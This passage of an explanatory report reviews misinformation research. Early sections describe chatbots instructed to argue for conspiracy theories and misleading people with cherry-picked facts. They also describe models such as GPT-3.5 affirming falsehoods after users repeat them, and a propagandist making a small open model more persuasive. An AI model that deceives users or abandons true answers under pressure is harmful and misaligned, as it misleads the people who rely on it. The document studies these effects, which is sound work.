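The figures are average changes in belief, in points out of 100. The chatbots did not consistently change average belief more when they argued for the truth, although very large changes were more common when they argued against a theory. GPT-5.2 was the exception. When told to argue for a theory, it usually argued against it, and belief fell by 14 points.

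Telling GPT-4o to be truthful reduced the effect of arguing for a theory by about two thirds but hardly changed the effect of arguing against one. In about 15% of conversations, the model no longer argued for the theory as instructed. In the others, it could still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context, so a fact-checker who examined those claims one at a time would find little to correct.

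The researchers then told the misled participants what had happened, and a second chatbot conversation rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, this reduced belief in the theory by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. Although the rebuttal repeated the theory again, it did not reinforce belief in it, at least within the session.

The correction may still not have undone all of the false conversation's influence. People who had heard only arguments against their theory finished 12.1 points below their starting belief, about six points lower than the people whom the chatbot had first misled. But the two groups heard different rebuttals, so the gap is only a rough measure of any remaining influence.

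False arguments had less effect on what people said they would post. In the fourth experiment, conversations against a theory reduced the share of participants who would post in support of it by 23.9 percentage points, while conversations in favour increased it by at most 8.8 points. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately find plausible, though these were only mock posts.

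### Repeating a falsehood to a chatbot

Users can also try to persuade the chatbot. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a test of this by Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2026. They gave seven models 100 false statements, such as "All fungi are plants", and repeated each one 50 times in the same conversation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet affirmed a falsehood in 0.08% of its 5,000 responses, and GPT-3.5 did so in 12.3%. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest rate of the other five, at 3.1%.

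These averages don't show how answers changed during the conversations. GPT-3.5 affirmed three of the 100 statements at first and 18 by the fiftieth repetition. Sometimes it switched back and forth between agreeing and disagreeing. Some of this change could come from the length of the conversation rather than the repetition. The count also includes replies that rejected the statement but added another significant falsehood.

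In a second test, the researchers used increasingly forceful arguments and then insults. ScholarPeer's *Repeated Falsehoods Can Make AI Models Change Their Minds* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 affirmed falsehoods in 22.2% of its replies, though sarcasm made many of its replies hard to classify. Kelley's *Study* reports that four of the seven models corrected all their errors when the researchers showed them those errors in a new conversation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected none of its errors, but it had made only four. Developers have since released newer versions of these models, so the exact rates are mainly of historical interest.

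The results matter for debunking because a chatbot has to stick to its correction when a believer disagrees. The conspiracy conversations lasted only three rounds, but a user who argues for an hour might eventually get the answer he wants and take it as independent confirmation.

Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, looked for something closer to the illusory truth effect. They told four small models to act as social-media users and showed them five feeds of four posts each, with one post repeated in every feed. The models then rated the repeated statement and three new ones from 1 to 7, for truth or for one of three other qualities. If repetition raises ratings for all four qualities, this may reflect a general preference for familiar material, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. An illusory truth effect should raise truth ratings in particular.

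| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

The table shows how much higher or lower the models rated repeated statements than new ones, based on about 336,000 ratings. Only Gemma's pattern looks much like the human effect. Repetition raised Qwen's importance ratings more than its truth ratings, and it did not reliably change GPT-5-nano's truth ratings. Anyone who uses simulated people to predict how a rumour will spread could therefore get a different answer with a different model.

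Even Gemma's results are not evidence about human memory, because similar ratings can have different causes. Theories of the human effect are about how people read, remember and forget. A chatbot's reply depends on the text of the conversation so far, which normally still contains both the claim and any earlier rejection of it, word for word. In a new conversation, that text is gone unless the system has saved it. A model may agree with a repeated falsehood because its training rewarded agreeable answers, or because agreement is a likely continuation of the conversation. It may also have learned to imitate human ratings from text that people wrote.

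### Who runs the chatbot and who talks to it

The same kind of argument can correct a false belief or create one, so a chatbot's effect depends on who gives it instructions. GPT-5.2's refusals show that a developer can make a capable model hard to use for deception, but a propagandist can choose another model or adapt one. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small model that anyone can download and added a system that picked the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies. This increased the model's effect from about six points to nine, roughly the same as a much larger commercial model's. Restrictions on the leading chatbots therefore can't prevent propagandists from using other models to deceive people, though they can protect people who ask the leading chatbots an honest question.

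The experiments also don't test whether people would choose to talk to a chatbot. Researchers recruited most participants through online panels, and participants had agreed to complete a study before they met the chatbot. In the British experiments, they stayed for seven turns on average, though two were enough to earn their fee, so many probably found the conversation interesting. But we don't know how many would have started it without being paid.

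People who use a chatbot to check a claim may also discount an answer they dislike. Wang (2026), in *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, asked American adults to use ChatGPT to evaluate claims about climate change. How credible they found ChatGPT depended mainly on the participants themselves. Those who already accepted the scientific consensus found it more credible, as did those already familiar with it.

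The number of people a message reaches can matter more than how strongly it affects each of them. In the experiments after the two shootings, the conversation reduced belief by about seven points and the list of facts by about one. If those figures held elsewhere, a chatbot would reduce belief more than a leaflet listing the facts only if more than one believer used it for every seven who read the leaflet. A propagandist's chatbot is also limited by how many people use it, unless he can put it somewhere people already go for answers.

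The council can use these findings without building a chatbot. It can ask residents why they believe the rumour and answer those reasons with its test results, in person or in a single written reply. Publishing the results would also give ordinary chatbots accurate information to draw on, which matters if propagandists are trying to fill those chatbots' sources with falsehoods.

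## Trials of reading habits and training

A resident who sees the reservoir rumour online has to judge it before any correction reaches her. Researchers have tested several habits and kinds of training that might help, and the best-supported habit takes only a few seconds.

### Judging a claim at first sight

A meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues found that repetition had much less effect on people who judged whether a claim was true when they first read it (0.10, confidence interval −0.03 to 0.23) than on people who did an unrelated task (0.42) or simply read or listened to the statements (0.47).

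Those averages mostly compare different studies, but experiments that randomly assign the first task have similar results. *An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth* (Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh, 2020) reports four such experiments, with 68 to 103 people in each. Some participants first rated how interesting statements were, while others rated how true they were. Everyone then rated the truth of those statements and some new ones. Many of the false statements contradicted common knowledge, such as "The fastest land animal is the leopard". The last two experiments ended with a quiz to check which of the correct answers each person knew.

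The table shows how much higher participants in the fourth experiment rated repeated falsehoods than new ones, on a scale from 1 to 6. They waited two days before giving their final ratings.

| First task | Participant knew the correct answer | Participant did not know it |
|---|---|---|
| Rating interest | +0.20 | +0.14 |
| Rating truth | −0.09 | +0.17 |

Judging whether a claim was true removed the effect of repetition when people knew enough to reject the claim, but not when they lacked that knowledge. People who made this judgment and people who didn't had all read in advance that some statements were false, so the benefit came from the judgment, not from the warning.

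Knowledge may not always be necessary, however. In *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025) used claims about invented brands, so participants had no prior knowledge to draw on. Repetition made the claims more believable to 527 people who had only read them, but had no measurable effect on 519 who had judged whether they were true. The two groups were in separate experiments, and the final ratings came only a minute or so after the first list.

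Bell and colleagues suggest that people sometimes rely on their memory of an earlier verdict instead of on how familiar the claim feels. If so, the protection should fade as they forget the verdict. Nadarevic and Erdfelder (2014), in *Initial judgment task and delay of the final validity-rating task*, found that repetition had no effect ten minutes after people had judged statements, but did after a week. Ye and colleagues put the limit at about two days, although one of the two papers they cite is the one by Brashier and colleagues, in which repetition still did not make known falsehoods seem truer after two days. The protection may therefore last longer when people judge from knowledge than when they guess. It is unclear why judging helped with invented brands but not with unfamiliar trivia, which repetition made more believable even when Brashier and colleagues tested people immediately.

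The habit also works with news. Calvillo and Smelter (2020), in *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*, found a smaller repetition effect for headlines in two experiments with 575 people when participants first focused on accuracy. Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, tested headlines about COVID-19 on 997 people in India, 1,184 in the Philippines and 239 professional content moderators, who review posts for technology companies. Repetition made false headlines more believable to people who had first rated them for interest, but not to people who had first rated their accuracy. Everyone gave their final ratings in the same session, so the experiments don't show how long the benefit lasts.

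### Warnings and reminders

A warning requires less effort from readers, but the evidence that it works is weaker. Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman (2020), in *Only Half of What I'll Tell You is True*, told some participants that half of the trivia statements they were about to read were false. In the first of three experiments, 220 students rated the statements three to six days later. Across the experiments, repetition had more than twice as much effect on participants who had not been warned as on those who had. A warning given only with the final ratings made no detectable difference.

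Ye and colleagues found less benefit when they compared studies. The average effect of repetition was 0.34 with a warning before the first reading and 0.44 without one, and the difference was not reliable. But many papers don't report whether participants received a warning, and studies that give one may differ in other ways. Jalbert and colleagues assigned warnings at random, so their results are better evidence that a specific warning can help. They also suggest that typical experiments, which do warn people, underestimate the effect of repetition in everyday life, where people rarely get such a warning.

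Reminders to think about accuracy can also affect what people share. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, reviews the evidence. In a field experiment on Twitter, a single reminder improved the quality of the news people shared over the next 24 hours. The average effect across studies is small, though, and in one study the effect wore off after a few headlines. Reminders had no effect in a study of American conservatives and Spanish far-right voters.

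### Leaving the page

A reader who knows nothing about a subject can use lateral reading, which means leaving a page to check other sources about it before reading it closely. For *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched 10 historians, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate websites. The historians and students tended to stay on the page, where a professional design or an official-sounding name often misled them. The fact-checkers quickly opened new tabs to find out who ran the site, and they reached better conclusions in less time.

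Suppose a neighbour sends the resident a link to a page by the "Reservoir Safety Institute", headlined "Refugees poisoned our water". The page has a logo, a quotation from a chemist and a graph of contamination levels. The resident could study the graph for ten minutes and still not know whether it was made up.

Instead, she opens a new tab and searches for the institute's name. She scans all the results before clicking on any, because the first may be the institute's own site. A regional newspaper reports that campaigners against housing in the barracks set up the institute last month. She then searches for the town's name and "bitter tap water" rather than the headline's exact words, which would tend to lead her back to sites that repeat it. She finds the council's test results and a report about a corroded pipe. After three minutes she can close the original page without having read it.

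In *Lateral reading on the open Internet* (2022), Wineburg and colleagues tested six 50-minute lessons in high-school government classes across an American school district, with 499 students in all. Students who took the lessons improved more at judging online sources than those who had their usual classes. The APA statement mentions two digital literacy programmes, one of them by McGrew and colleagues, whose benefits were still present after three weeks but faded over time.

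Shorter instruction may also sometimes help. In two online experiments with 5,387 people, Panizza and colleagues (2022) tested a pop-up that advised users of a simulated social network to check other websites. More people checked, but their judgments became more accurate only when they didn't already know the source. One-off lessons have a mixed record. Van der Linden and colleagues cite a one-hour session in India that did not help people recognise false health claims, and a review of 28 health-related media literacy programmes in which those lasting at least five hours were more likely to work than those lasting less than one.

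Searching can also backfire if the results are poor. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (2024), by Aslett and colleagues, reports that people who searched online to check false news articles became more likely to believe them. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality sites. Data voids can cause the same problem for chatbots. This finding is compatible with the results on lateral reading, because those lessons teach people how to choose among search results, while these participants were only encouraged to search. The resident should still be careful if the only pages she finds about the poisoning come from sites she has never heard of.

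### Choosing what to ignore

Three minutes is too long to spend on everything in a feed, so Kozyreva, Wineburg and colleagues (2023) recommend "critical ignoring", which means deliberately choosing what not to read. They suggest that people remove temptations from their surroundings, for example by muting accounts or turning off notifications. They also recommend using lateral reading to decide whether a page deserves attention, and not responding to people who post to provoke.

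The paper proposes the three habits but does not test them together. Lateral reading is the only one with much direct evidence that it helps people judge information. The experiments on unfollowing partisan influencers and removing untrustworthy sources from feeds come closest to testing the first habit, and their results were mixed.

Readers still have a good theoretical reason to ignore some claims. A claim they never read can't become familiar to them, and they won't have to remember later that it was false. Ignoring works best when readers can recognise a worthless source before reading its claims, but headlines often make this impossible by stating the claim in full.

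### Training people in advance

Prebunking usually warns people that someone may try to mislead them, then shows them a weakened example of the falsehood or technique and explains what is wrong with it. It is also called inoculation, by analogy with vaccines. Some versions deal with a single issue. For example, a council might tell residents in advance, "People may blame newcomers for problems with the water. The pipes are old, and we publish our tests every week." Others teach people to recognise a technique that could appear in many different stories, such as emotional language or a conspiracy theory.

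*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments, with 11,759 people, on how long the effects of such training last. The first used a text about the scientific consensus on climate change, and the second used *Bad News*, a game in which players spread mild misinformation of their own. The other three used short videos about emotional language. Some participants received a second treatment, or booster, after eight or nine days. The table gives standardised effects compared with control groups.

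| Training | Immediately | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days, no booster | After 29 days, with booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video | 0.30 | – | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The experiments measured different outcomes, so the rows aren't directly comparable. In the text experiment, participants estimated what share of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. A misleading petition lowered the average estimate from 84% to 80%. Among people who had first read the prebunking text, the average rose from 85% to 92% despite the petition, so they had evidently learned a fact from the text as well as being prepared for an attack on it. In the game experiment, participants rated how reliable misleading posts were, and in the video experiments, they tried to tell manipulative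 posts from neutral ones.

According to the paper's discussion, the video's effect ends within two weeks, but in the largest experiment there was still an effect after 29 days. That experiment also compared three boosters. A video that reviewed the signs of emotional manipulation raised the final effect to 0.44. Repeating the original video gave 0.25, and a video that only reminded people of the threat gave 0.26, both close to the 0.23 among people who had no booster.

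Maertens and colleagues conclude that the training lasts as long as people remember it. This is plausible, since the reminder of the threat improved neither memory nor resistance. But repeating the original video improved people's memory of the lesson at least as much as the memory booster did, and they were still hardly better at spotting manipulation than people who had no booster. Unless the difference was due to chance, the memory booster must have helped in some way that the memory test didn't measure. In the text experiment, the gain from a booster was not statistically significant either. People who take such a course should probably review it later, but it isn't yet clear what the review needs to contain.

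### Better judgment or more suspicion

After playing *Bad News*, people rate false posts as less reliable. They might have become better at recognising misinformation, or they might trust everything less. Even the difference between their ratings of true and false items can't always show which explanation is right. Philip Higham, a psychologist at the University of Southampton, and his colleagues point out that this difference depends partly on how strictly people rate the items.

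Suppose a reader finds true news items more plausible than false ones, by one standard deviation on average, and accepts any item whose plausibility is above some threshold. If his threshold is low, he might accept 93% of true items and 69% of false ones, a difference of 24 percentage points. Training makes him more suspicious, and he raises his threshold by one standard deviation. He now accepts 69% of true items and 31% of false ones, a difference of 38 points. His discernment seems to have improved by 14 points, although he is no better at telling true items from false ones.

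Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study how people notice faint signals, avoids this problem by converting the percentages before subtracting them:

*d*′ = Φ⁻¹(share of true items accepted) − Φ⁻¹(share of false items accepted),

where Φ⁻¹ reverses the normal distribution function Φ used earlier. In the example, *d*′ is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 before the training and 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1 afterwards, so it correctly shows no improvement.

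Researchers who used such methods have reached opposite conclusions. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed five studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*. When the true and false items were comparable, the games led players to call more items of both kinds false without improving their ability to tell them apart. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that games and videos did improve this ability, without making people more suspicious overall. Another pooled analysis, of raw data from 30 experiments with 30,530 people, reached the same conclusion as Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, though most of its participants had received other kinds of training or none.

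The choice of test items might explain much of the disagreement. People who have learned to distrust angry language will do well if the false items are angry and the true ones are bland. They will do worse if the true items include an angry report about a hospital that let patients die. Training in manipulation techniques teaches people to recognise manipulation, which is useful, but a manipulative post can be true and a calm one false. Stephan Lewandowsky and Sander van der Linden, two of the researchers behind the favourable analysis, also worked on the booster experiments. A joint reanalysis with the critics, using test items agreed in advance, would therefore be particularly valuable.

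### What suspicion costs

In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes and colleagues (2024) tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage about misinformation in three survey experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three measures reduced belief in false claims but also made accurate information seem less credible.

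Even a small loss of this kind can matter, because people usually see far more true news than false news. Suppose 20 of the next 1,000 stories someone reads are false, and a course makes her 10 percentage points less likely to believe a false story and 2 points less likely to believe a true one. She will then believe two fewer false stories and about 20 fewer true ones. The course could still be worthwhile if the false stories are dangerous, but an experiment with equal numbers of true and false stories would greatly overstate its benefit.

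People may already be too suspicious. *Belief in & interventions against misinformation* reports that participants misjudged true news more often than false news in 203 of 303 experimental results. However, the APA statement notes that extra scepticism can be an artefact of studies that show people more false items than true ones, and that a little doubt is healthy when a reputable outlet exaggerates. Feedback on their answers can also help people avoid doubting too much.

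### Following reliable news

People who doubt too much true news may benefit more from seeing more of it than from learning to spot falsehoods. In a 2024 trial in France and Germany, Altay, Hoes and Wojcieszak asked 3,395 users of Instagram and WhatsApp to follow two accounts for two weeks and turn on notifications. Some participants followed news organisations, and the others followed accounts on subjects unrelated to news. Those who followed the news learned more about current affairs, became better at telling true stories from false ones, and came to trust the news more. In contrast, the measures tested by Hoes and colleagues made accurate information less credible to participants.

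The trial doesn't show whether the benefits last beyond two weeks, or whether people would keep following the accounts outside a study. But its results fit the earlier finding that people who left Facebook for a month knew less about politics afterwards. A resident who already follows the regional newspaper may also see its report on the corroded pipe before she sees the rumour.

The kind of news source probably matters. Gehle, Schemer and colleagues (2026), in *News Consumption and Misinformation Recognition*, asked people in several countries about statements for and against Russia. Those who relied on newspapers were better at telling true statements from false ones, and those who got news through messaging apps were worse. Television and social media made no difference. This was a survey, so people who are good at judging news may already prefer newspapers. The French and German trial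 delivered reliable news partly through WhatsApp, which suggests that the app itself is not the problem.

### What specialists agree on

Seven researchers wrote the APA statement, and all agreed on its contents. The association adopted the statement's recommendations in February 2024 and published the full text in October 2025. The statement focuses on health, but most of its evidence comes from research on misinformation in general. The researchers agree that people should not repeat a false claim without correcting it, that corrections should come often and from sources the audience trusts, and that the effects of corrections fade. They also agree that correcting a belief may not change what people do, so a health campaign needs other methods, such as counselling or incentives.

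In the statement, van der Linden, Jon Roozenbeek and their co-authors recommend prebunking as the "first line of defense", with regular boosters and training in media and digital literacy. This goes further than the evidence they review. They acknowledge that few studies have tested prebunking outside laboratories and online surveys, that those few did not measure whether people shared less misinformation, and that researchers have rarely compared the different approaches. Van der Linden and Roozenbeek also develop and test prebunking themselves. Their expertise is a good reason to include them, but the recommendation would carry more weight if independent groups had shown that prebunking works better than, for example, following a newspaper.

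### A routine for readers

These steps run roughly from the quickest to the slowest.

1. On first reading a claim, decide whether it is true. In the experiments by Brashier and colleagues, this stopped repetition from making known falsehoods more believable, for at least two days.
2. If the claim matters and you can't judge it, leave the page and find out who is behind it. Wineburg and colleagues taught this to high-school students in six lessons.
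3. If the search finds only unfamiliar sites, leave the question open. Aslett and colleagues found that poor search results made false stories more convincing.
4. Before sharing anything, think again about whether it is accurate. A reminder to do so improved what people shared in the Twitter experiment that van der Linden and colleagues describe.
5. Follow two reliable news organisations and turn on notifications. This is what participants did in the trial by Altay, Hoes and Wojcieszak.
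6. After any course on manipulation, go over the warning signs again about nine days later, as the most successful group did in the video experiment by Maertens and colleagues.
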